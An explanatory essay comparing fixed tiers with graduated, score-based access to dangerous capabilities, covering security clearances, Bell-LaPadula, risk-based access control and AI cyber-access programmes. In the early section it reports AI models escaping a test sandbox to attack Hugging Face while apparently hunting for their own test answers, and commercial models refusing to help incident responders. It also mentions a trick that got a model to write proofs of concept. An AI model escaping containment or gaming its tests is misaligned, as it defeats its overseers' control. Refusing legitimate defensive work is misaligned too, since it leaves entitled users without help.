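# Fixed trust tiers and graduated access: two ways to grant dangerous capabilities

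## What has to be decided when a dangerous capability is granted

An access regime is the rules by which a government or company decides who may hold or use something that can do great harm. Governments run such regimes for state secrets, dangerous pathogens and advanced computer chips, and AI companies now run them for models that can break into computer networks. Some regimes sort people and organisations into a few fixed tiers, each with its own entry requirements. Others use graduated access, in which permission changes in small steps, or continuously, as evidence comes in. That evidence may update a numerical estimate of risk (score-based access), or it may be a record of good conduct that earns a newcomer more access over time (earned access).

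### A security firm asks for a model that writes exploits

A small penetration-testing firm might ask an AI company for a model that can write working exploits. Clients pay such firms to attack their networks and find weaknesses before criminals do. An exploit is code that uses a software flaw to gain control of the machine running the software. A working exploit goes further than a proof of concept, which, as Anthropic explains, shows that someone can reach or reproduce a bug, but not that they can do harm with it.

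A company that gave the model to anyone who asked would struggle to tell honest testers from thieves, because they type much the same things. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of "find vulnerabilities in my code", which might come from a programmer about to fix the flaws or from someone looking for a way in. An incident in July 2026 gave some idea of the possible harm. OpenAI was testing how well two of its models could write exploits, with the usual safety filters off, when the models broke out of their sealed test environment and attacked another AI company, according to Foreign Policy's *The OpenAI Hack Shows the Genie Is Out of the Bottle* (2026). That company, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, reported in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that the intruder stole credentials and moved through several internal computer clusters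 over a weekend, leaving more than 17,000 logged events. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) reported that the models were looking for the answers to their own tests. Nobody had ordered the attack, and a person who did order one could presumably get a model to do at least as much.

Withholding the model from everyone also has drawbacks, and the same incident exposed one of them. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the intruder's log with commercial models, the providers' safeguards blocked the material because they could not distinguish a victim's responders from an attacker. The staff turned to GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that anyone can download and run. The refusal therefore delayed the people with the best reason to use a capable model, without keeping such a model out of circulation.

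Reuters' *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* (2026) reports that Anthropic's vetted partners found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July 2026. That figure overstates the benefit so far, because finding a flaw protects nobody until it is fixed. When the US government restricted two Anthropic models in June 2026, nearly 150 security leaders signed a letter of protest, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). The dispute reportedly centred on a trick that got one of the models to write proofs of concept, which defenders use every day. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, argued that any fix for the trick would make the model less useful to defenders.

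The remaining decision is which applicants to admit, and companies with similar worries have made it differently. In April 2026 Anthropic gave its Mythos Preview model to about 40 organisations, while OpenAI planned to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams once they passed verification, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026).

### Reliability, drift and two kinds of error

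The firm in the example is a recipient, meaning the person, organisation or country that gets a capability. A recipient's reliability is the chance that it will neither misuse the capability nor let it leak. Reliability is a chance because the grantor has to decide before it can know how the recipient will behave.

Leaks belong in the definition because they can happen without malice on the recipient's part. On the day Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, a handful of people in a private chat group reportedly gained access to it, partly because one of them worked for an Anthropic contractor. *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) relayed reports that the group had not used the model for attacks. It also quoted David Lindner, a security executive who thought a leak was almost inevitable once thousands of people at the approved companies could use the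 model. A simple calculation supports his view. If each of 2,000 people has an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of causing a leak, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.999²⁰⁰⁰, or about 86%, so an organisation can be a poor risk even when nearly everyone in it is trustworthy.

The decision can be wrong in two ways, by giving access to an unreliable recipient (a false grant) or by denying it to a reliable one (a false refusal). Drift, a change in a recipient's reliability after the grant, can also turn a sound grant into a false one without any new decision.

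Peter Williams ran Trenchant, a unit of a US defence contractor that builds exploits for the US government and its allies. Over three years he stole eight exploit components and sold them to a Russian broker, and in February 2026 a judge sentenced him to 87 months in prison, according to the Department of Justice's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months*. He had worked for Australia's signals intelligence agency and joined one of Trenchant's predecessor firms in 2016. His wife said he changed around 2020, and he first wrote to the broker in April 2022, as reported in Zero Day's *The Sad Decline of Trenchant Exec Who Had Everything*. Her account comes from a letter asking the court for leniency, so it should carry somewhat less weight. Still, whoever trusted Williams in 2016 may well have judged him correctly at the time.

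Trenchant then promoted Williams to general manager in October 2024, while he was stealing, and had him oversee the internal investigation into the thefts. Williams kept his access, while a developer under him lost his job and the access that came with it. The developer denies taking anything, and prosecutors say he took the blame for what Williams did.

False refusals are harder to notice than false grants. A false grant of this sort ends in court, where the damage is given a figure (Williams admitted to a loss of $35 million for his employer), while a false refusal usually leaves no trace beyond a bug that stayed open a little longer. O'Shei (2026), in *Gating GPT-6 Cyber buys time but shifts the risk*, complained that vetting favours companies with money for compliance and leaves out the volunteers who maintain open-source software. This overstates the rules, since both OpenAI and Anthropic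 accept applications from individuals. But a maintainer who never applies, because the paperwork looks like a week's work, goes without access just as if the company had refused.

### Competence and intent

A recipient can be unreliable because it is incompetent or has bad intent. For example, a careless testing firm might leave a password in a public file or aim a tool at the wrong company's server, while a dishonest one might sell an exploit.

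Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, sort the harms that AI can cause partly by who, if anyone, has bad intent, because the remedies differ. They argue that ordinary safety engineering, such as testing, can drastically cut the risk when there is no adversary. They are writing about AI systems and their users, but the reasoning applies to any recipient. A trial exposes a clumsy firm because the firm is as clumsy there as on the job, but a dishonest firm can recognise the trial and behave well during it.

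The two qualities therefore need different evidence, and application forms tend to collect more for one than for the other. Under Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, a small testing firm that wants to do exploit work must provide a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two testers with certificates in offensive security, and a recent report, work statement or client reference. Most of this shows that the firm exists and knows its trade. The firm must also attest to background checks, which bear on honesty, and to controls such as replacing access keys at least every seven days, which bear on carelessness. Williams would have easily met the skill requirements, and his skill was part of the danger. He told FBI agents that an insider could carry code off Trenchant's isolated network on a phone or an external drive, and later admitted that he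 had done so himself.

The same caution applies to evidence the grantor gets later. Two hundred clean jobs are good evidence of competence, because accidents happen by chance and a careless firm would probably have had one by then. They are much weaker evidence about intent, since someone planning a single large theft has good reason to keep the small jobs clean. A blunder doesn't show malice either, and the difference matters because training may correct incompetence but would make a thief more capable.

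### Four questions for any regime

Whoever designs an access regime has to decide, in writing or by default, where a newcomer starts, how much access each level gives, what evidence changes someone's level, and what happens after bad news.

A stranger can start with no access, with the access the general public has, or with more if their documents justify it. These approaches can also be combined. If the testing firm applies for exploit work and qualifies for a lower tier, Anthropic gives it that tier while continuing to review the rest of the application.

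Access levels need not be evenly spaced. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports how often its models completed advanced requests, such as chaining exploits together or bypassing a login. The standard model completed 1.5% of them, the same model at the first vetted level completed 2.0%, and a specialised model at the next level completed 95.0%. The test counts answers regardless of quality, and the last comparison changes the model as well as the permission. Even so, almost all of the difference on these requests is between the first vetted level and the next. The lower step matters for other work. In a demonstration in OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026), an earlier model refused to write an exploit for a published flaw for the general public. It wrote the exploit for a vetted defender, but declined to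 run it against a live target.

Evidence about a recipient can come from the application, from watching what the recipient does, or from outsiders who report a problem. A grantor that reads only the application will never see how the recipient's behaviour changes after access is granted. Anthropic generally requires recipients in its programme to let it retain their data so that it can look for misuse.

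When a grantor learns of a problem, it can warn the recipient, narrow the grant, end it or call the police. Anthropic reserves the right to narrow or withdraw access at any time if it sees activity that violates its policies. It can do so because it offers hosted access, meaning the model runs on computers that the company or its cloud partners control, and they can cut a customer off. Access cannot be withdrawn this way once someone has the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because anyone with a copy can run and alter it. Similarly, a judge in Washington could not take back what the Russian broker knew about eight exploit components.

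### Granularity and responsiveness

Arguments about fixed tiers often confuse two properties of a regime: granularity, which is how finely it divides access into levels, and responsiveness, which is how quickly access changes when new evidence arrives. The two can vary independently, although coarse regimes have a reputation for being slow and fine ones for being quick. For example, a company could revise a three-tier list every morning but leave a score with two decimal places unchanged for four years.

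| | Slow to change | Quick to change |
|---|---|---|
| Few levels | US security clearances under the older rules: three levels, with a fresh investigation of Secret holders every ten years | Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program: three tiers, which the company can narrow or withdraw at any time |
| Many levels | The US Defense Department's cybersecurity scores for contractors: from −203 to 110, good for up to three years | Classifiers that estimate the probability of harm in a user's activity: any value from 0 to 1, open to revision as the user works |

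From 2020, the Defense Department required contractors that handled sensitive but unclassified information to have a score for how well they protected it. A firm might earn 97, lose its whole security team the next month, and still have a score of 97 two years later. A scale fine enough to distinguish 97 from 96 would not help the department notice that the firm's score was out of date.

The quick column also needs qualifying, because a right to withdraw access at any time helps only if somebody notices the violation. How quickly a provider can respond therefore depends on monitoring as much as on the rules. Shah and colleagues suggest restricting users who often set off safety monitors. A provider could do that with a plain block, but the classifier score would then be much finer than the access it controls.

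### Updating on a warning sign

Suppose a grantor believes 2% of its recipients are unreliable. It watches for a warning sign, such as a burst of activity at odd hours against a system the recipient never mentioned. The sign appears in 50% of unreliable recipients and 5% of reliable ones. If a recipient shows this sign, how likely is it that the recipient is unreliable?

It is easiest to count. Of 1,000 recipients, 20 are unreliable and 980 reliable. The sign appears in 10 of the 20 and in 49 of the 980, so 59 recipients show it, and 10 of those are unreliable. In symbols:

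P(unreliable | sign) = (0.50 × 0.02) / (0.50 × 0.02 + 0.05 × 0.98) = 0.010 / 0.059 ≈ 17%

The sign raises the chance that a recipient is unreliable more than eightfold, but the recipient is still probably reliable. If the grantor cuts off everyone who shows the sign, it stops 10 unreliable recipients and wrongly refuses 49 reliable ones.

Because the sign is ten times as common among the unreliable (50% against 5%), it multiplies the odds of unreliability by ten, from 1:49 to 10:49. A second such sign would raise the chance to about 67% if it were independent of the first, but two alarms from the same detector on the same night are not independent. If a dishonest recipient knows what the grantor watches for and avoids it, the ratio for that kind of recipient falls towards one, and a log with no warning signs is almost no evidence about intent.

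Whether a 17% chance of unreliability is too high depends on how the possible harm compares with the benefit. Let *p* be the chance that the recipient is unreliable, *B* the benefit of access if it is reliable and *H* the harm if it is not. Access is worth giving when (1 − *p*)*B* exceeds *pH*, or equivalently when *p* is below *B*/(*B* + *H*). If the harm from exploit-writing is twenty times the benefit, the limit is about 4.8%, so the firm that qualified at 2% no longer qualifies at 17%. At a lower level of access, where the model only helps to sort and check known flaws, the harm might be three times the benefit. The limit would then be 25%, so the firm should keep that access despite the warning sign on its record.

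## The case for a few fixed levels

The calculation above requires a figure for the chance that a recipient is unreliable. The US government clears people for its secrets without calculating that figure. An official called an adjudicator reads the applicant's file and decides whether the person is an acceptable risk. If so, the person becomes eligible for one of three levels, on the same terms as everyone else at that level.

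### How a US security clearance works

Officials classify a document by the damage its disclosure could be expected to do. Confidential means damage to national security, Secret means serious damage, and Top Secret means exceptionally grave damage. A reader needs a clearance at least as high as the document's level. The government investigates applicants more closely for Top Secret clearance than for the lower levels. For Confidential and Secret, investigators rely mainly on records, such as criminal and credit histories, and follow up anything that looks wrong. For Top Secret, they also interview the applicant and people who know them, such as neighbours and former employers.

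The adjudicator then applies the same criteria whatever the level. They come from the *National Security Adjudicative Guidelines* (2017), published by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which sets clearance policy. The guidelines cover thirteen subjects, including foreign influence, debt, alcohol, drugs and the handling of protected information. For each subject, they explain the concern and list conditions that may disqualify an applicant and conditions that may excuse the problem. An applicant with a criminal record may still qualify, for example, if the offence was long ago and is unlikely to recur. Adjudicators must weigh all reliable information, good and bad, and resolve any doubt in favour of national security, so ODNI accepts more false refusals in order to have fewer false grants.

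To read a classified document, a person needs both a clearance and a "need to know", meaning that their official work requires that particular document. An analyst with a Top Secret clearance who studies submarines may not open a Top Secret file about an informant in Peru, and ODNI counts an attempt to do so as a security concern. The need-to-know requirement limits how much information any one unreliable person can take.

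A 2004 law also requires agencies to recognise each other's clearances, and the National Counterintelligence and Security Center, part of ODNI, publishes the policy. An agency sometimes clears a person who does not fully meet the standard, because the benefit clearly outweighs the concern or because extra monitoring can contain it. The agency must normally record that exception in a government database, so that a second agency can see it before relying on the clearance.

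### What published levels make possible

Written criteria and procedures let outsiders check whether officials follow them. In 2014 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, checked how agencies revoked clearances. According to Bureaucracy Times' *The Review ODNI Agreed to in 2014 Is Still Not Done* (2026), GAO found that contractors could appear before an administrative judge before the decision, while military and civilian employees of the Defense and Homeland Security departments could appear in person only on appeal. GAO also found that the Coast Guard was telling its members they could not bring an attorney, which violated the governing order.

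The episode partly supports the argument for written rules. The auditors could fault the Coast Guard because it had violated a written order. But they could not establish how many people had received a proposal to revoke their clearance, because neither department kept count. An audit also doesn't ensure that problems are fixed. GAO asked ODNI to review whether to merge the two procedures, and twelve years later that recommendation is still open.

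Published criteria should also make favouritism harder, since an official who wants to admit a friend has to show that the friend meets the guidelines or record an exception. This works best where the criteria are strict. A law in force since 2008 bars current users of illegal drugs from any clearance, and no agency may waive it. The same law bars people who have served at least a year in prison from the most sensitive programmes. Agencies can waive that bar but must justify each waiver in writing and report the number every year. Most of the thirteen guidelines are looser. ODNI asks adjudicators for "an overall common sense judgment", so two sensible people could judge the same debts differently.

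The argument from coordination is stronger. The Department of Energy replaced its own copy of the 1997 guidelines with ODNI's version, in a rule that covers access to nuclear material as well as secrets. An Energy official can therefore interpret a Secret clearance from the Defense Department without repeating the work behind it. A risk score of 83 would mean much less to a second agency, unless both agencies used the same formula on the same data at about the same time. In AI, *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and O'Brien, 2026) proposes three named levels of access for outside evaluators, partly so that evaluators, companies and policymakers can understand each other.

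Finally, a level can carry duties. People cleared for Top Secret must report more about their foreign finances than people cleared for Secret, and their employers must store documents more securely. An employer can learn three sets of duties and build its rooms to match, but rebuilding them whenever its score changed by a few points would be impractical.

### When a rule costs less than a judgement

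A grantor can settle in advance what disqualifies an applicant ("no illegal drug use in the past year") or leave the matter to whoever decides the case ("no drug use that casts doubt on the applicant's judgement"). Lawyers call the first a rule and the second a standard. *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) compares their costs. A rule usually costs more to create, because somebody has to work out the right answer before any case comes up. A standard usually costs more to use, because applicants have to guess how officials will interpret it and officials have to work out the answer each time.

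A rule is therefore cheaper than a standard when there are many similar cases. Suppose a rule costs $400,000 more to write, but each decision costs $200 under the rule and $1,000 under the standard. The rule saves $800 per case, so it is cheaper after 500 cases. In general, the rule is cheaper when the number of cases exceeds *F*/(*s* − *r*), where *F* is the extra cost of writing the rule, and *r* and *s* are the costs of one decision under the rule and under the standard. A government that clears hundreds of thousands of people a year is probably far beyond that point, but Anthropic may not have reached it when it chose its first 40 or so organisations for Mythos Preview.

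This sum leaves out the harm from mistakes. A rule applies even to people its drafters never considered, and sometimes a grantor decides that judging individual cases is worth the money. In August 2026 the FBI stopped automatically rejecting some job applicants with past encounters involving prostitution and began considering the circumstances, according to Scripps News' *FBI to consider some applicants with history of prostitution* (2026).

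Judgement may also be getting cheaper. The agency that runs most federal background checks says AI has cut them from months to hours (DiMolfetta, 2026, *AI is taking background checks from 'months to hours,' clearance agency says*). If AI cut the cost of a decision under the standard from $1,000 to $300, the rule in the example would need 4,000 cases to pay for itself instead of 500. That would matter to a company with a few hundred applicants but hardly to the Pentagon. A background check only gathers facts, which a rule needs too, so the saving on judgement itself may be smaller.

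Kaplow adds that people are more likely to obey a law when they can easily find out what it requires. A testing firm that can read the entry requirements can tighten its controls before it applies, which makes its clients safer.

None of this yet favours a *small number* of levels. Kaplow treats how detailed a law is separately from whether its content is settled before or after people act. A grantor could publish a formula that produces a score to two decimal places and still get most of the advantages of a rule. The reasons for having few levels are mostly practical, like the vault, but a more formal one comes from computer security.

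### No reading up, no writing down

In the early 1970s the US military wanted people with different clearances to share a computer. Bell and LaPadula (1973), in *Secure Computer Systems*, worked out conditions under which such a machine would never show a file to someone not cleared for it. In their model every file has a level and a set of need-to-know categories, and so does every program that runs on a user's behalf. A program may have access to a file only if

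level(program) ≥ level(file), and categories(program) ⊇ categories(file)

where ⊇ means "includes everything in". A program with a Secret label and the category *submarines* can read a Confidential file about submarines. It cannot read a Top Secret file on the subject, or a Secret file that also carries the category *Peru*. This is the rule against reading up.

The proof that the rule works is short. The machine counts as secure if every file open to a program passes the test. If it starts secure, the labels never change, and it opens a file only after checking that the file passes, then it stays secure. After each step, the files that were already open still pass because no label has changed, and the new one passes because the machine checked it. Within the model, this proof provides the "absolute rather than probabilistic determinacy" that Bell and LaPadula wanted.

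The system must also restrict writing, because a Top Secret program could otherwise copy what it reads into a Confidential file, where anyone with a Confidential clearance could read it. The 1973 report gives an example in which a program adds secret material to a file with a lower label. Later volumes turned the remedy into a general rule against writing down, which means that a program may not write to a file below its own level. Even if an honest user mistakenly runs a program with hidden malicious code, the rule prevents that program from passing secrets downwards.

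The ≥ sign would work just as well with a score of 71.3 as with the word "Secret", but a score that is a running estimate can fall. Bell and LaPadula extended their proof to cover clearances that rise and files whose classification falls, but not clearances that fall, which they thought raised "severe questions" about whether the system would be viable. If a user's score drops from 72 to 69 while a file marked 70 is open, the machine has a security breach by its own definition, and the user will still remember what they read after the file is closed.

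Fine labels also cause a problem even if they never change. If everyone has an individual score, a colleague at 71 can send a report to a colleague at 72, who can't reply because that would be writing down. Almost every pair of colleagues could communicate in only one direction. With three levels, most people who work together have the same label and can write to each other freely. The guarantee therefore needs definite, stable labels, and people can work under it only if there are few labels.

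The guarantee is also narrower than it sounds. McLean (1987) described an imaginary machine, System Z, that answers any request by lowering every label to the bottom level and then granting the request. Each of its states passes the test for security, although the machine protects nothing. Some defenders of the model replied that it tacitly includes a "tranquility" principle, which forbids changing the level of a file in use. The University of Texas at Austin's *Tranquility and BLP* describes a looser version that allows changes that respect the spirit of the policy. Either version rules out System Z, but the labels themselves can still be wrong. A spy who holds a genuine Top Secret clearance passes every check, so the system depends entirely on the adjudicator who granted the clearance.

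### Three tiers for AI

Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, propose fixed levels of access to AI. Tier 1 is for learning and offers deliberately limited models that anyone may download anonymously. Tier 2 is for research and development. Its users may have to register, prove their identity and accept monitoring, with stricter conditions for more capable models. Tier 3 holds the most capable systems. Only vetted organisations could use them, and nobody could download the weights. These organisations' activity would be recorded, and the operator could cut off their access.

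Four measures, or axes, decide a system's tier:

- *Capability*, which assessors judge from the computation used in training, from benchmark scores and, above all at the border of Tier 3, from tests of dangerous abilities.
- *Autonomy*, on a scale from 0, for a system that only responds to prompts, to 4, for one that can acquire resources, start other agents or change how it runs.
- *Consequence*, which is higher in fields such as biological design and critical infrastructure.
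- *Usage and safety*, which combines the developer's declared purpose with evidence that the safeguards work.

Each axis suggests a tier, and the highest one wins:

T = max{T_capability, T_autonomy, T_consequence, T_usage/safety}

A mathematics tutor might rate Tier 1 for purpose and consequence and Tier 2 for capability. If it can act on its own for long periods, it rates Tier 3 for autonomy, and this highest rating puts the whole system in Tier 3. Averaging the four ratings would give 1.75, which rounds to Tier 2. The rule stops a developer from using a harmless purpose to offset a dangerous ability.

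It also makes systems more likely to be placed too high than too low. If a system belongs in Tier 1 on all four axes, and assessors have an independent 10% chance of overrating it on each, it has a 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34%, chance of ending up in too high a tier. Toh and Jain would presumably accept this for the same reason that ODNI resolves doubts against the applicant, but it is a heavy burden on a school that wanted a tutor.

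Toh and Jain consider three ways to assign tiers. Companies could do it themselves, which would be fast but leave nobody to verify the result. Regulators could set thresholds in law, which would be authoritative but slow and coarse. Toh and Jain prefer a third option, in which independent bodies such as national AI safety institutes would check each developer's declared purpose and safety evidence. An international standards body would publish the criteria, much as the Internet Engineering Task Force does for internet protocols.

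The proposal is untested, and it covers only part of the problem. Its four axes classify AI systems but don't determine who should have access to them. On that question, Toh and Jain offer little beyond the requirement that Tier 3 organisations be vetted. A regulator that adopted the scheme would know that an exploit-writing model belonged in Tier 3, but would still have to decide whether the small testing firm should have it.

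The three levels are also less fixed than they look, and even their advocates seem to have found three too few. Conditions tighten gradually within Tier 2, and the mathematical version of the model includes a limit on the breadth of access that can take any value from 0 (none) to 1 (anonymous download for everyone).

### Objections and replies

One objection to fixed levels is that they are coarse, since two people with Secret clearances may differ a great deal in reliability. Need to know divides access much more finely: three levels combined with ten categories allow 3 × 2¹⁰, or 3,072, labels. But the categories follow people's jobs, so a careless analyst and a careful one on the same project get the same files. A better defense is that ODNI lets an agency clear someone on conditions, such as extra monitoring, restricted access or regular financial statements. This meets the objection by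 borrowing from graduated access, and ODNI treats it as an exception to the normal process.

People also tend to stay at the level they receive. Keeping a clearance takes little effort, while removing one requires somebody to build a case. According to Bureaucracy Times, the Defense Department revoked the eligibility of 16,146 military and civilian employees and 2,499 contractors in the five fiscal years to 2013. That is about 3,700 people a year, out of a cleared workforce of millions. This could mean that nearly everyone was reliable or that the department missed many people who were not. ODNI's list of exceptions includes a code for people who keep their eligibility although their reinvestigation is overdue.

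Defenders have a fair answer to part of this criticism. A level makes someone eligible for access but doesn't grant it, so an analyst who changes jobs should lose the old files while keeping the level. A reform called Trusted Workforce 2.0 replaces periodic reinvestigations with continuous vetting (ongoing automated checks of records). A slow removal process also protects people from a superior with a grudge, and an employee at risk of losing a career might reasonably want it even slower.

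The criteria can also get stuck, and the defence of fixed levels is weaker on this point. ClearanceJobs (2017), a site for people with clearances, reports that officials spent eight years studying the 2005 guidelines and consulting other agencies before ODNI signed the current ones in December 2016. Coordination among many grantors is one of the best reasons to have common levels, but it also means that many grantors have to agree before anything changes.

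The last objection is that dishonest applicants can learn from published criteria what to imitate. RAND, a research organisation, advises people considering a cleared job to read the guidelines in full, and a would-be thief can do the same. But much of the evidence comes from records kept by other people, and nobody can rewrite ten years of credit history in the month before applying. Lying on the form is itself a ground for concern. Some imitation is also useful, because an applicant who pays off debts in order to pass becomes harder to bribe.

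These replies work against an opportunist, but not against a foreign intelligence service that chooses a recruit for their clean record. ODNI concedes that there is "no positive test for allegiance", only signs of its absence, and a careful service will pick someone who shows none of those signs.

Keeping the criteria secret would not help much. A foreign intelligence service could send several applicants, compare those who passed with those who failed, and work out roughly what the adjudicators wanted. An honest applicant who was refused would have only that one result, and could not tell whether it was a mistake.

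## The case for access that follows a running estimate of risk

In 2004 JASON, a group of scientists who advise the Pentagon, argued in *Horizontal Integration* that the clearance system allowed plenty of unmeasured risk, even though it appears to allow none. People who could not do their work within the rules were going around them.

The Washington Times (2004) quoted several of JASON's examples. Officials knowingly underclassified documents so that they could carry them between meetings. Images from the Predator surveillance drone had no classification, and troops improvised ways to protect them. Clearances came so slowly that many soldiers effectively could not get one. William Leonard, who ran the office that oversees government secrecy, broadly agreed. But he pointed out that the rules permit agencies to classify certain information without requiring them to, so the agencies presumably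 created some of the rigidity themselves.

Computer permissions show a similar pattern. Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa (2026), in *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning*, cite one vendor's analysis in which cloud accounts used only 1% of their permissions. The other 99% exposed the owners to theft and error without helping anyone work.

### Risk tokens

JASON wanted agencies to judge the risk of each transaction. Someone who reads a document once on a secure screen ("soft access") is less likely to leak it than the same person with a paper copy ("hard access"), but a clearance allows both or neither.

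To compare such cases, JASON proposed a unit called a risk token, equal to the risk of letting an average person with a Secret clearance see one document, only on screen, for one day. According to Parkinson and colleagues, riskier access would require more tokens, employees might get new tokens every year, and anyone who needed more would have to ask a manager.

Suppose viewing a document on screen for a day requires one token, a paper copy requires five, and each analyst gets 500 tokens a year. An analyst could view 500 documents on screen, take 100 on paper, or mix the two. An agency with 1,000 analysts would know that it had accepted at most 500,000 tokens of risk, and it could issue more in a crisis. Clearances don't limit the total risk in this way. However, JASON did not explain how to decide whether a paper copy should require five tokens or fifty.

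### How fuzzy multi-level security computes risk

Bell and LaPadula's rule against reading up in effect puts the chance of a leak at 0 when the reader's clearance is high enough and at 1 when it is not. In *Fuzzy Multi-Level Security* (2007), Cheng, Rohatgi and colleagues at IBM and the US Defense Department replaced this jump with a curve.

They define risk as the expected damage:

risk = (value of the information) × (probability of unauthorised disclosure)

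The value is the damage that disclosure would cause. It grows by a constant factor *a* with each level of sensitivity, so a document at level *ol* is worth *a*^*ol*. The probability depends partly on how tempted the reader is to leak, which they measure with a temptation index:

TI = *a*^−(*sl* − *ol*) / (*m* − *ol*)

Here *sl* is the person's clearance level and *m* is a number above the highest sensitivity the system handles. The numerator grows when the document's sensitivity exceeds the person's clearance. The denominator shrinks as the document's sensitivity approaches *m*, so the same gap is more dangerous near the top of the scale. Cheng and colleagues make the temptation infinite at *m* because they think no machine should decide who reads documents that sensitive.

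A second formula turns temptation into a probability between 0 and 1:

P₁ = 1 / (1 + e^(−*k*(TI − *mid*)))

The parameter *mid* is the temptation at which the probability of a leak is 50%, and *k* sets how steeply the probability rises around that point. The table below applies their example settings (*a* = 10, *m* = 11, *k* = 1, *mid* = 3) to a reader with clearance level 5.

| Document level | Temptation index | P₁ | Value | Risk | Bell and LaPadula's rule |
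|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.014 | 4.8% | 10,000 | 480 | allow |
| 5 | 0.167 | 5.6% | 100,000 | 5,600 | allow |
| 6 | 2 | 26.9% | 1,000,000 | 269,000 | refuse |
| 7 | 25 | almost 100% | 10,000,000 | 10,000,000 | refuse |

The old rule treats levels 6 and 7 alike, although level 7 is about 37 times as risky on these figures.

The table doesn't include accidental disclosure. Cheng and colleagues add a second probability, P₂, for a slip of the tongue by someone with little need for the information. They measure need to know on a scale from 0 to 1, and P₂ is lower for people with a stronger need. The total probability of disclosure is P₁ + P₂ − P₁P₂. If P₂ were 10% for the level 6 document, the total would rise from 27% to 34%.

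### Bands, measures and budgets

The organisation then divides the scale of risk into bands. The system allows access below a "soft boundary", allows it with precautions between that and a "hard boundary", and refuses it above the hard boundary. Suppose the soft boundary is 10,000 and the hard boundary is 1,000,000. The reader in the table can open documents at levels 4 and 5 as usual, can open level 6 with precautions, and cannot open level 7.

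Those conditions can deter a leak, prevent it or limit the damage. The organisation might audit the access closely and have someone review the reason for it, confine the reader's software to an isolated environment, or slow the flow of data. It could also restrict what the reader may open later.

Each reader also has a risk budget, like the limit on a credit card, and the system deducts from it for any risk above the soft boundary. Reading the level 6 document would use about 259,000 units. From time to time, managers would compare what each person achieved with the risk they used, and raise or lower that person's limit.

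Cheng and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary brokerage where a hedge fund manager sometimes needs detailed secrets about one company before making a large bet. Ordinary clearances would give the manager every company's secrets or none. A budget would allow access to one company's secrets at a time, leave a record, and run out if the manager sought too much. During a market panic, the firm could move the boundaries to let more people see more, then move them back.

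This makes access decisions much finer-grained but not much more responsive. The formula's main inputs are a clearance and a sensitivity label, both fixed levels. If a reader becomes less reliable, the estimated risk stays the same until somebody changes the clearance. Peter Williams, the executive who sold Trenchant's exploits, had both the authority and the need to handle them, so his accesses would probably have fallen below the soft boundary and incurred no charge. *Risk Based Access Control with Uncertain and Time-Dependent Sensitivity* (2010) extends the method by treating clearances and labels as probability distributions that can change over time. A grantor could then record growing doubt about someone, but would still need a reason for that doubt.

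### The trust algorithm in NIST's guidance

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) describes a way to use such reasons in *Zero Trust Architecture* (SP 800-207, 2020). A zero-trust network does not trust users just because they are inside it, and it checks each request for access. It decides using what NIST calls a trust algorithm, whose inputs include the request, what the organisation knows about the user and the device, the requirements of the resource, and current intelligence about threats.

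NIST distinguishes between criteria-based and score-based versions of such algorithms. A criteria-based algorithm requires a request to meet a list of conditions, such as a recent software update and the right job title. A score-based algorithm weights each piece of evidence, combines the evidence into a confidence score, and compares that score with a threshold. If the score is too low, the system can refuse the request or grant less access, for example by letting the user read a file but not change it.

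NIST also distinguishes singular algorithms, which evaluate each request on its own, from contextual algorithms, which factor in the user's recent history. In its example, a personnel officer normally opens 20 to 30 employee records a day. If the officer's account suddenly requests more than 100, a contextual algorithm can raise an alarm. A singular algorithm would approve every request, because the officer is allowed to open each record. NIST prefers contextual algorithms where an organisation's equipment can support them.

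The two distinctions are independent, which weakens the case for scores a little. A plain rule such as "no more than 100 records a day" would catch the personnel officer without a score. A score is more useful when several weak signs of risk occur together, such as an unfamiliar device, an odd hour and 60 records, none of which would justify a refusal alone.

### A score that ends in four buckets

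*KYA* (Quadri, 2026) describes Know Your Agents (KYA), open-source software that gives people, AI agents and automated service accounts a contextual trust score from 0 to 100. Each starts at 50. By default, the system deducts 2 points when it blocks an action or refuses a tool for lack of permission, 3 for trying to use a tool outside the approved list, 10 for leaking data and 15 for crossing between tenants, which are customers who share a system that is supposed to keep their data apart. The system restores lost points over time.

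The score puts each recipient in one of four buckets: trusted (75 or more), neutral (40 to 74), risky (15 to 39) or blocked (below 15). Suppose a security firm uses an AI agent to test several clients' networks, and the agent regains one point for each quiet day.

| Day | Event | Change | Score | Bucket |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Agent starts work | | 50 | neutral |
| 1 | Leaks a client's data | −10 | 40 | neutral |
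| 1 | Tries an unapproved tool | −3 | 37 | risky |
| 11 | Ten quiet days | +10 | 47 | neutral |
| 12 | Reaches into another client's data | −15 | 32 | risky |
| 12 | Leaks data | −10 | 22 | risky |
| 12 | Leaks data again | −10 | 12 | blocked |

The score can take about a hundred values, but it leads to only four labels, so an agent at 39 gets the same label as one at 15. This is hard to avoid, because whoever acts on a score has only a few options, such as allowing the work, watching it more closely or stopping it. In the terms used earlier, KYA has few levels, and an agent can move between them quickly.

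The finer number still matters because it lets small violations add up. Four attempts to use unapproved tools would take a new agent from 50 to 38, moving it from neutral to risky, although no single attempt would justify that change. KYA also lowers an agent's score for the misconduct of other agents it has put to work. A similar rule at Trenchant might have reduced the trust placed in Williams when suspicion fell on the developer under him.

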